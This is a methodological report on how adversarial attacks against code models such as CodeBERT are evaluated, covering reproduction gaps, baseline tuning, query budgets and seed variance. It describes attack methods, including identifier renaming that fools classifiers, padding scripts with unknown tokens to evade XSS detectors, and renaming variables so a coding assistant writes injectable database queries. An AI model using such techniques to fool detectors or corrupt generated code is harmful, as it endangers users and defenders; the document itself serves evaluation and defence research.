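- **The victim model.** Each group fine-tuned its own CodeBERT. The earlier group followed the recipe of CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmark tasks for code models, but raised the maximum input length to 512 tokens. The later group also followed published recipes, CodeXGLUE's among them, and does not state a length. If its model read shorter inputs, renaming a variable that appears only after the cut-off would have had no effect.
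- **The candidate pool.** In the pseudocode of Yang and colleagues, ALERT collects substitutes separately for each place where a variable occurs and then merges the lists. With 30 per occurrence, a variable that occurs five times could have up to 150 candidates. Du and colleagues give 30 as "the number of candidate identifiers", which could mean 30 per occurrence or 30 in all.
- **The pair.** Neither paper spells out whether the attack may rename variables in both programs of a pair or only in one.
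- **The code.** A small change to data loading can alter which programs, names or labels the attack receives.

The two papers do not contain enough information to choose among these explanations. Running the later version of ALERT on the earlier victim model, and the earlier version on the later victim model, would narrow them down. The cause lies in training if the success rate changes with the victim model, or in the adaptation if it changes with the attack code. Both groups released their code, so the experiment is feasible if the fine-tuned models still exist or can be retrained.

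The gap between ALERT's published and rerun rates matters for Du and colleagues' comparison of BeamAttack with ALERT. On this task and model, BeamAttack scored 22.43%, well above the rerun ALERT (14.48%) but below the published ALERT (27.79%) and slightly below the published greedy search. The published ALERT rate is not a fair baseline, because it comes from a different fine-tuned model. But if a fault in the adaptation weakened ALERT, that fault would account for some or all of BeamAttack's eight-point lead. A paper that proposes a new attack should therefore report each baseline's published rate beside its rerun rate wherever the model and data match, and discuss any large difference.

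### Changing a baseline for the sake of fairness

Some differences from the original are intentional and documented. ACCENT has a parameter that caps how many names it may replace in one program. To make the comparison fair, Du and colleagues removed the cap, so that ACCENT could change as many names as its competitors, and set its number of candidates per name to 30. But in their discussion of threats to validity, they write that they follow the original papers exactly for parameters specific to one attack, and the cap is such a parameter.

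Removing the cap gives ACCENT more chances to succeed, which makes the comparison of success rates more even. It can also make ACCENT look worse on another measure in the same paper, the share of names that each attack changes, because the cap existed to limit those changes. Du and colleagues therefore tested a variant of ACCENT, and their results are little evidence of how the published attack would have done. Running both versions would show how much the cap matters. If the budget allows only one, a label such as "ACCENT without cap" in the results table would at least prevent confusion.

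Du and colleagues could reproduce four attacks directly, but their StyleTransfer attack has no single original. It combines common statement-level edits from four other papers and tries up to 500 edited versions of each program. It succeeded on only 0.42% of programs against CodeBERT in clone detection. They conjecture that clone detectors learn to ignore such edits because many training pairs already differ in this way. This is plausible, but a fault in the composite could also produce a near-zero rate, and there is no published figure to compare it with. Testing the attack on a model known to be vulnerable to these edits would help distinguish between these explanations. StyleTransfer's success rate of 21.97% against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection suggests that it was not completely broken.

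### Why a matching accuracy is not enough

Authors who retrain a victim model usually defend the reproduction by showing that its accuracy matches published values. Yang and colleagues do this for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and Du and colleagues do it for their three models. Both groups conclude that their victim models are adequately fine-tuned. The check is useful because an undertrained model may be unusually easy to fool.

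But the check only measures the victim model's accuracy on unedited programs. It cannot detect a faulty parser, a truncated candidate pool, a search that stops too early or even an attack that fails to run at all, because none of these affects that accuracy.

A victim model's ordinary accuracy does not determine how easy it is to attack. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were 96.97% and 97.36% accurate on clone detection, yet ALERT's success rates against them were 27.79% and 7.96%. On the same task, Du and colleagues report F1 scores of 96.52% for CodeGPT and 96.82% for PLBART, another pre-trained code model, but ACCENT's success rate was 23.55% against CodeGPT and 51.64% against PLBART.

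Because these are different models, the figures do not show how much the success rate would vary between two fine-tuning runs of CodeBERT. But they show that models whose accuracies differ by less than half a point can differ two- or threefold in vulnerability. Two CodeBERT models with accuracies of 96.97% and about 96.3% could therefore also differ in robustness, and the usual defence would not reveal it.

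Researchers can check their copy of a baseline attack directly by first running it on the original victim model and data. They move it to the new setting only after confirming that it comes close to the published success rate. If the original model is no longer available, they can retrain it several times and attack each copy, which shows how much of any remaining gap could come from training alone. For ALERT, Du and colleagues could have compared success rates directly only on CodeBERT for clone detection, the one combination of model and dataset that the two papers shared.

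### When a rerun reproduces the artefact

A close match with the published success rate can also be misleading. *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from web security. Cross-site scripting places a malicious script in a web page so that it runs in a visitor's browser. In 2022, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that learns from rewards, to modify such scripts until neural detectors labelled them harmless. They reported escape rates (the share of modified scripts that a detector misses) above 90%.

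Pasini and colleagues had to rebuild the attack from the paper's text because the code, the detectors' training data and the trained models were unavailable, and the original authors did not reply to requests. The original detectors were trained on about 90,000 examples. Pasini and colleagues started with a public dataset of about 15,000 and, after filtering, balancing and splitting it, had 5,767 for training. They also replaced the learning algorithm, because their software library's version did not support the kind of choices this agent makes, and left out two commercial detectors that they could not obtain.

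They trained ten agents against each of three neural detectors: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a recurrent network (LSTM) and a convolutional network (CNN). Despite the substitutions, the average escape rates were close to the originals for two detectors and higher for the third.

| Detector | Escape rate, original | Escape rate, rerun | Escaping inputs no longer malicious after preprocessing | Escape rate with a validity check in training |
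|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 99.73% | 99.73% | 97.84% | 97.37% |
| LSTM | 92.04% | 98.62% | 97.31% | 98.13% |
| CNN | 99.24% | 98.25% | 92.57% | 96.89% |

Pasini and colleagues then asked why the attack worked so well. They built an automatic check that loads an input into a simple test page and looks for changes in the page's structure. If the structure stays the same, the input has lost its malicious property. Only 6–7% of the escaping scripts failed this check in the form the agent produced.

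Before a script reaches the neural network, the detector splits it into tokens, keeps those among the most frequent 10% in its training data, and replaces all others with a single placeholder. Placeholders made up about 6% of the network's input for unmodified scripts, but 44–47% for the scripts that escaped detection. After this preprocessing, 93–98% of the scripts that escaped detection were no longer malicious, so the network's "harmless" classification was usually correct for the input it received.

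Most of the scripts that escaped detection were still dangerous to a browser, which receives them without this preprocessing, and Pasini and colleagues stress that such an escape is just as useful to an attacker. But the original escape rate mainly measured a weakness in the preprocessing, so it was poor evidence of how well the neural networks recognise malicious scripts. A defender could address that weakness by rejecting inputs with too many unknown tokens.

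The replication reproduced this artefact because it followed the original description of the preprocessing. Pasini and colleagues take the close match as a strong sign that the new dataset and learning algorithm did not significantly affect the outcome. But they later point out that any method that fills a script with unknown tokens would evade detectors of this kind, which weakens that inference. Two quite different attacks could therefore both reach nearly 100%, so a close match at that level is weak evidence that the rebuilt attack resembles the original.

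To remove the artefact, they retrained the agents with a penalty for any script that was no longer malicious after preprocessing. Placeholders fell to about 2% of the network's input, and at most 0.11% of the escaping scripts failed the check. The escape rates hardly changed, staying between 96.89% and 98.13%. The detectors were therefore easy to evade, although the original experiment had not shown it. This result depends on one public dataset and one implementation of the check. The original finding might not have held, so the new experiment was needed to test it.

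Attacks on code models could hide a similar artefact. Yang and colleagues note that CodeBERT splits a very long variable name into many tokens. If a program already fills most of the 512 tokens the model can read, long random names may push its last lines past that limit. The victim model would then answer wrongly because part of the program is missing, and a faithful rerun would reproduce the error at the same rate. Researchers can test for this by comparing what remains of the original and changed programs after truncation, and by reporting the attack's success rate separately for programs that lost code.

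## Which attacks are run, and with what settings

A success rate applies to one victim model under one attack with particular settings. Du and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters by running five attacks against three models on three tasks, using more than 150,000 target programs and over 100 million queries. The victim models date from 2020 and 2021, so the success rates themselves are out of date.

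| Task | Victim model | MHM | WIR-Random | ACCENT | ALERT | Statement-level rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 47.13% | 35.00% | 21.58% | 14.48% | 0.42% |
| | CodeGPT | 43.90% | 35.43% | 23.55% | 6.59% | 0.27% |
| | PLBART | 45.89% | 30.23% | 51.64% | 9.10% | 0.68% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 57.12% | 18.17% | 31.10% | 4.23% | 21.97% |
| | CodeGPT | 29.68% | 13.11% | 24.95% | 4.75% | 9.04% |
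| | PLBART | 25.09% | 22.23% | 35.07% | 17.28% | 25.58% |
| Code summarization | CodeBERT | 93.80% | 79.84% | 64.85% | 48.58% | 29.97% |
| | CodeGPT | 87.11% | 52.90% | 21.17% | 23.50% | 6.71% |
| | PLBART | 90.76% | 62.00% | 53.73% | 54.37% | 14.45% |
| Average ASR | | 57.83% | 38.77% | 36.40% | 20.32% | 12.12% |
| Average queries per program | | 1,614 | 213 | 160 | 1,946 | 446 |
| Average minutes per program | | 4.39 | 0.52 | 2.75 | 4.31 | 14.72 |

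MHM has the highest average by a wide margin, but the order of the other attacks depends on the tasks. WIR-Random has a higher average than ACCENT only because of summarization. On the two classification tasks alone, ACCENT averages 31.3% and WIR-Random 25.7%. Statement-level rewriting almost never works in clone detection, but in vulnerability detection it does better on average than ALERT and slightly better than WIR-Random.

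Across the five attacks, the correlation between average number of queries and success rate is only 0.13, which gives little support to Du and colleagues' conclusion that attacks with higher success rates generally need more queries. ALERT makes the most queries and has the second-lowest success rate. Attacks that make fewer queries are not always faster, either. Statement-level rewriting makes a modest number of queries but is the slowest attack, because producing the edited programs takes so long.

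### When the attack reverses the ranking of models

In vulnerability detection, CodeBERT appears to be the weakest of the three models under MHM, with an attack success rate of 57.12% compared with 25.09% for PLBART, but the strongest under ALERT, with 4.23% compared with 17.28% for PLBART. Each model was tested on nearly 4,000 programs, so sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. ALERT's low success rate on CodeBERT also isn't due to fewer queries, since it made about 2,700 per program, compared with about 1,900 for MHM.

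MHM tests how models handle random names that don't fit the code, while ALERT tests how they handle renamings that a colleague might plausibly make. Someone who wants to get code past an automatic scanner can use any names, so MHM's ranking is the relevant one. If a person will also read the code, ALERT's ranking is more relevant.

Random names are probably not the whole explanation, because WIR-Random uses them too and PLBART is still weaker than CodeBERT against it. But WIR-Random made only 276 queries per program against CodeBERT. Perhaps CodeBERT withstands most random names and fails on a few that only a long search finds. Running MHM with ALERT's candidate names, as Yang and colleagues did for other models, would help separate the effect of the names from that of the search.

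*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar reversal. It introduced a renaming attack called RNNS and compared it with ALERT and MHM. In one of the tasks, Java250, a model must identify which programming problem a Java program solves. On this task, ALERT succeeded about equally often against CodeT5 (52.04%) and CodeBERT (50.50%), but MHM succeeded much less often against CodeT5 (30.59%) than against CodeBERT (74.03%).

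*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) reports opposite robustness rankings under two attacks for three models that identify a program's author. CARROT, which uses the victim model's gradients, succeeded on 44.44% of programs against CodeBERT, 31.68% against GraphCodeBERT and 20.56% against CodeT5. ALERT succeeded on 35.78%, 61.47% and 66.41%, respectively. The test set has only 132 files, but the differences of 24 and 31 points between CodeBERT and CodeT5 are too large to attribute to chance.

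### Average or worst case

When attacks rank models differently, researchers often average their success rates, which can let one attack determine the ranking. In Du and colleagues' vulnerability results, four of the five attacks succeed more often against PLBART than against CodeBERT, but the fifth, MHM, makes CodeBERT's average higher (26.52% versus 25.05%). Without MHM, the averages are 18.9% for CodeBERT and 25.0% for PLBART.

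An average over these five attacks estimates how often an attacker would succeed by picking one of them at random. Few attackers choose that way, and the average depends on how many variants of each idea the researchers included. MHM and WIR-Random both use random names, so random naming accounts for two-fifths of the weight in the average.

The worst case describes an attacker who can try every attack on a program and needs only one to work. It counts a program as broken if at least one attack succeeds:

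worst-case ASR = (programs broken by at least one attack) / (all attacked programs)

This rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of all the rates, so it lies between 57.12% and 100% for CodeBERT and between 35.07% and 100% for PLBART. The published rates are not enough to determine which model is weaker in the worst case, because that depends on whether the attacks break the same programs or different ones. Determining this would require the outcomes for each program.

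Tian and colleagues report part of this overlap for three attacks. On average, 30.68% of the target programs were broken only by their own attack, CODA, 7.48% only by CARROT, and 2.88% only by ALERT. Leaving out ALERT would lower the worst-case rate by about three points, and leaving out CODA would lower it by about 31. Adding an attack can raise the worst-case rate but never lower it, so two worst-case rates are comparable only if they come from the same set of attacks.

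The worst case across attacks suits a security claim about a single model. An average over attacks can still help track broad progress, provided the set of attacks stays the same and each attack's rate appears beside the average.

### Attacks chosen because they run

Du and colleagues started from twelve published attacks. They dropped three that need the victim model's parameters. They also dropped one that inserts fake API calls into whole classes, because their datasets contain single functions. Of the remaining eight, they kept the four they could reproduce directly and merged the other four into StyleTransfer, the statement-level composite.

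This is a sensible way to complete a large study, but it makes the selection depend partly on which attacks have code that runs. It also changes what the comparison shows about statement-level rewriting, because the composite, as described, does not use the victim model's answers to guide its edits. Its average of 12.12% is therefore a rate for unguided rewriting.

Guided rewriting may do considerably better. Strike, an attack from Duan and colleagues, uses the victim model's output to choose among structural edits before it renames anything. With renaming switched off, it averaged 28.89% on CodeBERT and 29.31% on CodeGPT over the three tasks, compared with 17.5% and 5.3% for the composite. The edits and the vulnerability data also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to guidance alone.

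Availability also shaped Duan and colleagues' own comparison. They compare Strike with four other attacks in clone detection but only two in each of the other tasks. The released code for ITGen, a renaming attack, covers only clone detection. CODA needs class labels, which summarization lacks. BeamAttack's code does not include the step that prepares identifiers from new data. Strike ranks first in all nine combinations of task and model, but six of those rankings include only two other attacks.

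The attack that runs on every model may also be the weakest one available. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) tested seven language models that identify a program's author, along with PbNN, an older neural network. They asked GPT-4o to edit programs according to 28 prompts, each describing one kind of change, and kept the 35,498 edited programs that passed their checks. These edits fooled PbNN 42.18% of the time. They fooled Code Llama more often, at 56.57%, but the researchers had fine-tuned only a small part of that model. Rates for the other six language models ranged from 15.72% to 28.74%, and Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that language models are less vulnerable than earlier techniques.

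They also ran ALERT on five of the language models. ALERT's renamings succeeded 67% to 80% of the time, while GPT-4o's renamings of the same kind succeeded 18% to 25% of the time. All five models therefore look far more fragile under ALERT than PbNN does under the prompts. The report gives no ALERT result for PbNN, so these data don't show which kind of model would hold up better against a strong attack. ALERT could not run on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama because it takes its names from a model trained to fill in hidden words, and these two were not trained that way.

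Dipongkor and colleagues defend the weaker GPT-4o attack as more realistic, because ALERT requires knowing which pre-trained model the victim was built on, and a remote service may not reveal that. This is a fair reason to report the GPT-4o results. But an attacker without that knowledge could still submit many edits and keep the ones that work best, whereas the GPT-4o edits are written in advance, without using the victim's outputs. The conclusion that language models are less vulnerable holds for this one-shot attacker.

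### Success rate as a function of queries

An attack that may ask more questions usually succeeds more often, so its success rate is really a curve. Let S(q) be the share of programs that an attack breaks within q queries. The curve can only rise, but attacks rise at different speeds. Here are two invented attacks on the same programs:

| Query budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 8% |
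| 500 | 33% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 38% |
| 3,000 | 36% | 52% |

Attack A tries its most promising names first and soon stops making progress, while attack B searches more widely and starts slowly. A would be six points better with a cut-off of 500 queries, and B would be sixteen points better with a cut-off of 3,000, even though both experiments were run correctly.

Plotting the whole curve takes almost no extra computation. The researchers run each attack up to the largest budget and record the query at which it first succeeds on each program. The same run then gives the results for every smaller budget. These results may be wrong only for an attack that adapts its search to its budget, because it might have searched differently with a smaller one.

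A similar problem arises with attacks on image classifiers, where robustness is plotted against the size of the change to the input. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that the curves of different models can cross, so a ranking at one size may not hold at another. In a related area, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) measures how often an attacking model can write a test that exposes a vulnerability in code generated by GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the success rate rose from 20.17% with one test to 40.34% with 10–20 tests. Weaker attackers levelled off earlier, so a small test budget would understate GPT-5.4's advantage over them.

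Attacks given the same number of candidate names can still differ in how many replacements they may try. Du and colleagues allow 30 names. WIR-Random goes through the identifiers once, so it tries at most 240 replacements on a program with eight identifiers, while MHM's 100 rounds allow 3,000. MHM's lead over WIR-Random may come as much from these extra tries as from its search method. With 250 queries, MHM would complete only about eight rounds, and the study does not report how often it had succeeded by then.

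Other papers use different settings for the same attacks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues say that ALERT has 60 substitutes per variable and that MHM chooses from 1,500 random words.

### What an average query count hides

Most papers reduce the cost to one number, the average queries per program. That average mixes successes, which stop early, with failures, which usually run to the limit:

average queries = ASR × (average for successes) + (1 − ASR) × (average for failures)

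In clone detection against CodeBERT, MHM used an average of 1,884 queries per program and failed on 52.87% of programs. If each failed attack used all 3,000 allowed tries, failures account for about 84% of the queries, and a successful attack took only about 630. The average therefore depends more on the researchers' limit than on how quickly MHM finds an adversarial example.

*HogVul* (2026), which attacks vulnerability detectors, compares efficiency by dividing the success rate by the number of queries. This favors attacks that stop early. In Du and colleagues' results, ACCENT would score 0.23 percentage points per query and MHM 0.04, even though MHM succeeds on far more programs. An attack that makes a single query and succeeds 1% of the time would score 1 percentage point per query, higher than both.

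A single number is not enough to rank attacks, as the two versions of Strike show. Against CodeGPT in vulnerability detection, Strike succeeded on 98.82% of programs with an average of 1,409 queries when OpenChat-3.5 wrote its structural edits. When GPT-5-nano wrote them, it succeeded on 91.54% with an average of 332 queries. An attacker who pays for each query may prefer the GPT-5-nano version, but one with free access would choose the OpenChat-3.5 version for its higher success rate.

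Counting queries to the victim model leaves out some of an attack's computation. Strike also makes an average of 3.7 to 5.4 requests per program, depending on the task, to the language model that writes its edits. Duan and colleagues report these requests separately and include their time in the running time. Wang and colleagues attacked a commercial code search model on 1,000 pairs of queries and programs with about 1,000 calls, while CodeAttack, an earlier method, used about 10.8 million. But their attack searches on a small substitute model, where calls are free, and they had to adapt CodeAttack from classification to search. Their attack saves money for an attacker who pays per call, but this does not mean that it needs 10,000 times less computation.

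### Tuning the new attack but not the old ones

Researchers know their own attack best and have a strong incentive to find settings that suit it. Tian and colleagues chose CODA's parameters in a preliminary experiment and used the recommended settings for CARROT and ALERT. Zhang, Ma and colleagues set two of RNNS's parameters after small trials. Duan and colleagues ran every baseline at its default settings but tried several values for each of Strike's main parameters on clone detection with CodeBERT. Strike's default values are close to the point where its success rate levels off.

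Default settings are a defensible choice for a baseline attack because its developers presumably chose them with care, but they chose them for other data and other victim models. When a tuned attack beats an untuned baseline, the reason may be a better method or only the tuning.

An attack's settings can affect its success rate more than the choice of attack does. RNNS normally accepts a new name only if it resembles the old one in meaning and differs in length by fewer than four characters. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed these two limits, RNNS's success rate against CodeBERT in authorship attribution rose from 73.39% to 91.74%, and the number of queries fell by more than half. That gain of 18 points is about twice RNNS's original lead over MHM, which succeeded 64.70% of the time on the same task. The limits put RNNS, the new attack, at a disadvantage in this comparison because they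 do not apply to MHM.

Tuning on the test programs adds a further bias. If fifteen settings all have a true success rate of 40% and each is tried on its own sample of 200 programs, the best will show about 46% on average by luck alone. Running all the settings on the same programs reduces this bias, because their results are then correlated, but does not remove it.

BeamAttack may have benefited in this way. It attacks identifiers in an order based on which kinds of statement had proved most vulnerable. Du and colleagues apparently measured that vulnerability on the same 4,000 programs per task that they then used to compare BeamAttack with ALERT. They also chose a different search width for each task. However, they repeated the comparison on three new datasets, and BeamAttack beat ALERT with all three models on each, though only by fractions of a point on Juliet.

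Du and colleagues found that BeamAttack outperformed ALERT against CodeGPT in both clone detection and summarization, but Duan and colleagues found the reverse when they ran both attacks at their default settings. In clone detection, ALERT succeeded on 12.49% of programs and BeamAttack on 9.62%. In summarization, the rates were 39.91% and 29.37%. The two groups may have trained CodeGPT differently or adapted the code differently, so tuning is only one possible cause of the discrepancy.

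Researchers may report results for a baseline attack they did not run. Tian and colleagues say they ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. Yet five of their ALERT rates, including 53.62% for CodeBERT in vulnerability detection and 7.96% for GraphCodeBERT in clone detection, match to two decimal places the figures that Yang and colleagues published in 2022. ALERT makes random choices, so ten new runs would be unlikely to reproduce those figures exactly, and they probably come from the earlier paper.

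Researchers can make the comparison fairer by trying the same number of settings for each attack on a separate set of validation programs, then fixing the settings before using the test set. If that takes too much compute, they can report the new attack's results with both its first reasonable settings and its best ones. The difference shows how much of the attack's lead came from tuning.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

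A successful attack that preserves the program's behavior proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one candidate pool and one budget, found none. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a lower bound on the share of programs that have an adversarial example. Robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

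This asymmetry matters most for defences. A defence can make an attack fail by removing the model's weakness or merely by disrupting that attack's search. Zhang, Ma and colleagues retrained CodeBERT on RNNS's adversarial examples and then attacked it again. On Java250, MHM's success rate fell from 74.03% to 6.65%, but ALERT's fell only from 50.50% to 42.91%. Tested against MHM alone, the retrained model would have looked almost fully robust.

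Zhang, Ma and colleagues also attacked models that Yang and colleagues had hardened by fine-tuning on ALERT's examples. In vulnerability detection, MHM succeeded on 92.23% of programs and RNNS on 95.37%, compared with 50.51% and 69.18% on Zhang, Ma and colleagues' own unhardened CodeBERT. The two models come from different groups, however, and may differ in ways other than the hardening. But in clone detection and authorship attribution, the hardened models resisted both attacks better than the unhardened ones.

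Stored adversarial examples are an even weaker test of a hardened model. Duan and colleagues collected programs on which each attack had succeeded and measured how many the fine-tuned models got right. After fine-tuning on Strike's examples, CodeGPT classified 89.78% of Strike's stored clone detection examples correctly. Nobody had searched for new examples against the fine-tuned model, so Duan and colleagues describe the result as performance on fixed sets.

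Researchers in machine learning security learned this lesson on image classifiers. They now expect adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and adjusted to it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice, which is that evaluators should use a diverse set of adaptive attacks and verify that each has converged, roughly meaning that more searching would no longer help.

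In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the defences' inventors had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against every defence. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for each defence.

The same problem has since appeared in research on defences against attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had kept testing new defences with fixed attacks and fixed settings. With simple adaptive changes, the attacks recovered substantially more of the data, so the earlier tests had overstated the protection.

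### The case for fixed attacks

If adaptive attacks need expert tuning each time, their results depend on who tuned them and for how long, so defences are hard to compare when the expert and the time spent differ. A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same test, takes a predictable amount of resources and lets other groups repeat it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues for adaptive evaluation but acknowledges that non-adaptive attacks are valuable for establishing a baseline measure of vulnerability.

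Image researchers widely use a compromise called AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks with fixed settings and automatically checks for convergence. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), its creators tested it on more than 50 models, and it is the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. Even fixed attacks need to be run under equal conditions, though. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that uneven computing budgets and unverified implementations bias robustness tests, and they built a benchmark that compares attack implementations under the same conditions.

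The code papers discussed here have converged on a common attack, ALERT, mostly by habit. It is the only attack that appears in all five comparisons, by Du, Duan, Tian, Zhang and Dipongkor and their colleagues. Using ALERT alone is a poor choice because it had the second-lowest average success rate in Du and colleagues' study and does not run on every model.

A broader fixed set of attacks would be practical for small victim models. Du and colleagues' five attacks together make about 4,400 queries per program, so running all of them on 370 programs, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points, would take about 1.6 million queries. That is practical on a local model such as CodeBERT but expensive on a commercial one, where a lower query budget, stated in advance and equal for every attack, makes more sense. The fixed set may be enough to compare undefended models. A claim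 that a new defence works also needs an adaptive attack, because the defence's designers could have studied every attack in the fixed set beforehand.

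## Randomness and repeated runs

Two runs of the same attack with the same settings on the same programs can give different success rates because several steps of the experiment depend on chance. Software makes its random choices using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Rerunning the code repeats those choices unless the seed changes.

### Where chance enters

| Source of chance | Example | Does it vary when the attack runs again on the same victim model? |
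|---|---|---|
| Training the victim model | Random starting weights, random order of the training examples | No |
| Candidate names | MHM draws each replacement name at random | Yes, with a new seed |
| The search | MHM sometimes keeps a name that raises the model's confidence | Yes, with a new seed |
| Sampled outputs | A code generator answers the same prompt in different ways | Yes |
| Changes to a hosted model | The provider updates the model or the software around it | Only if the change happens to fall between two runs |

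Some attacks choose one candidate pool for the whole run, so a lucky pool helps on every program. Time limits can also add randomness. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces GraphCodeAttack, which inserts code that never executes. Each attack has a 100-second limit, so a busy or slow computer would get through fewer queries, which might lower the measured success rate.

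Random sampling matters mainly for models that generate text or code. The temperature setting controls how random the output is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable next token. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use temperature 0 but note that Anthropic does not guarantee identical outputs even then.

One attack renames identifiers in a shared project so that a coding assistant that uses the code as context writes faulty or insecure code. Renaming one variable made GitHub Copilot write a database query that an outsider could hijack. The attack worked on versions 1.239 to 1.243, but the vendor had addressed the problem by the time the paper was submitted. Repeating the experiment now would test a different system, even with the same seed. Providers can also make changes without announcing them. Researchers can check for such changes by sending the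 same unmodified prompts before and after the experiment and comparing the answers.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose researchers train m victim models with different seeds and run the attack r times on each. The success rate of run j on victim i is then

ASR(i, j) = μ + V(i) + A(i, j)

Here μ is the average over all the victims that the training recipe could produce, V(i) is how far victim i lies from that average, and A(i, j) is the luck of one attack run. If V has variance σ_V² and A has variance σ_A², the average of all the runs has variance

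σ_V² / m + σ_A² / (m × r)

Three attack runs on one trained victim give m = 1 and r = 3. Suppose μ is 40%, this victim is eight points harder to attack than average, and chance shifts the three runs by −1, 0 and +1 points. The results are 31%, 32% and 33%, which are close to each other but at least seven points below μ. The victim's effect, V(1) = −8 points, is the same in every run, so it cancels when the runs are compared, and more runs on this victim would not reveal it.

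The luck of the attack has an upper limit. Let p(i) be the chance that the attack breaks program i in one run. If the attack makes its random choices separately for each of n programs, then

σ_A² = (sum of p(i) × (1 − p(i))) / n² ≤ p × (1 − p) / n

where p is the average of the p(i). Programs that always break or never break contribute nothing to the sum, so the actual variance is usually well below the limit. At a success rate of 40% on 400 programs, the standard deviation between attack runs is at most 2.4 points.

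### How much retraining changes the result

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022), Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues trained nine models on Devign with three seeds each. The F1 score had an average standard deviation of only 2.9 points across seeds, but predictions for 34.9% of test functions changed with the seed (31% for CodeBERT). The nine models were wrong 47% of the time on these unstable functions, compared with 19% on the stable ones.

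This instability changes which programs are attacked. When the three CodeBERT victims disagree about a function, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a pair disagreed on about 21% of the test functions on average. Only one model in the pair was right each time. At an accuracy of 64%, about one in six of the functions that pass the correctness filter for one victim therefore fail it for the other. Many of these are probably lucky guesses, which small edits flip most easily.

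Štorek and colleagues measured the effect on attack success rates. They fine-tuned each of three small models five times and attacked each copy once, with a new seed for both steps. The table gives means and standard deviations, in percent, for two of the attacks they ran.

| Task | Victim model | Accuracy | ALERT success rate | MHM success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 62.03 ± 0.88 | 62.35 ± 5.92 | 56.48 ± 9.14 |
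| | GraphCodeBERT | 62.95 ± 0.62 | 76.87 ± 5.00 | 75.64 ± 12.84 |
| | CodeT5+ | 61.74 ± 1.07 | 62.22 ± 8.02 | 82.81 ± 1.98 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 90.05 ± 1.33 | 19.32 ± 6.15 | 26.10 ± 8.98 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 97.30 ± 0.19 | 21.02 ± 2.89 | 32.78 ± 6.05 |
| | CodeT5+ | 84.95 ± 2.06 | 25.35 ± 5.16 | 37.97 ± 8.25 |

Attack success rates vary far more than accuracy does between copies of the same model. In clone detection, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy barely differed between copies, but MHM's success rate against them had a standard deviation of six points. Copies with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ in robustness.

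Because both seeds changed together, the table does not separate σ_V from σ_A, but the upper limit on σ_A helps. In clone detection, Štorek and colleagues used 400 test pairs, of which CodeBERT classified about 360 correctly. At ALERT's success rate of 19.32%, the luck of the attack can have a standard deviation of at most 2.1 points. The total is 6.15 points, so retraining must account for at least

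√(6.15² − 2.1²) = 5.8 points

or almost 90% of the variance. An estimate from five copies is rough, but it leaves little doubt about which part is larger.

Retraining could also explain the gap between the two published ALERT results for CodeBERT in clone detection, 27.79% from Yang and colleagues and 14.48% from Du and colleagues. If the standard deviation is 6.15 points for each victim, the difference between two independently trained victims has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and a gap of at least 13.3 points would arise about one time in eight. This comparison is loose because Štorek and colleagues' CodeBERT was less accurate than either of the earlier ones, but chance in training is still one of the most likely explanations.

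These victims are small, older models. For newer ones, the available measurements concern ordinary performance or safety rather than attack success. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) repeated its whole process, from generating training data to fine-tuning, four times on three code models with about 7 billion parameters, and found standard deviations of 0.33 to 1.49 points. Language tasks can be less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy of 18.22 across five seeds on one task, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points. It found no seed that was consistently better.

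Randomness in training and in sampling can add up. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data and scored how harmful their answers were at temperature 0.7. In the most extreme case, the score for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

### What published attack studies repeat

Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments three times and reported the averages without a measure of spread. They present the three runs as a remedy for randomness in both code insertion and the selection of target models, but the runs address only the insertion, because all three attacked the same fine-tuned models, which Yang and colleagues had published. In vulnerability detection, GraphCodeAttack succeeded on 79.9% of programs against GraphCodeBERT, and ALERT succeeded on 76.9%. That lead may be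 real for this particular copy of the model, but it is unknown whether it would remain after retraining.

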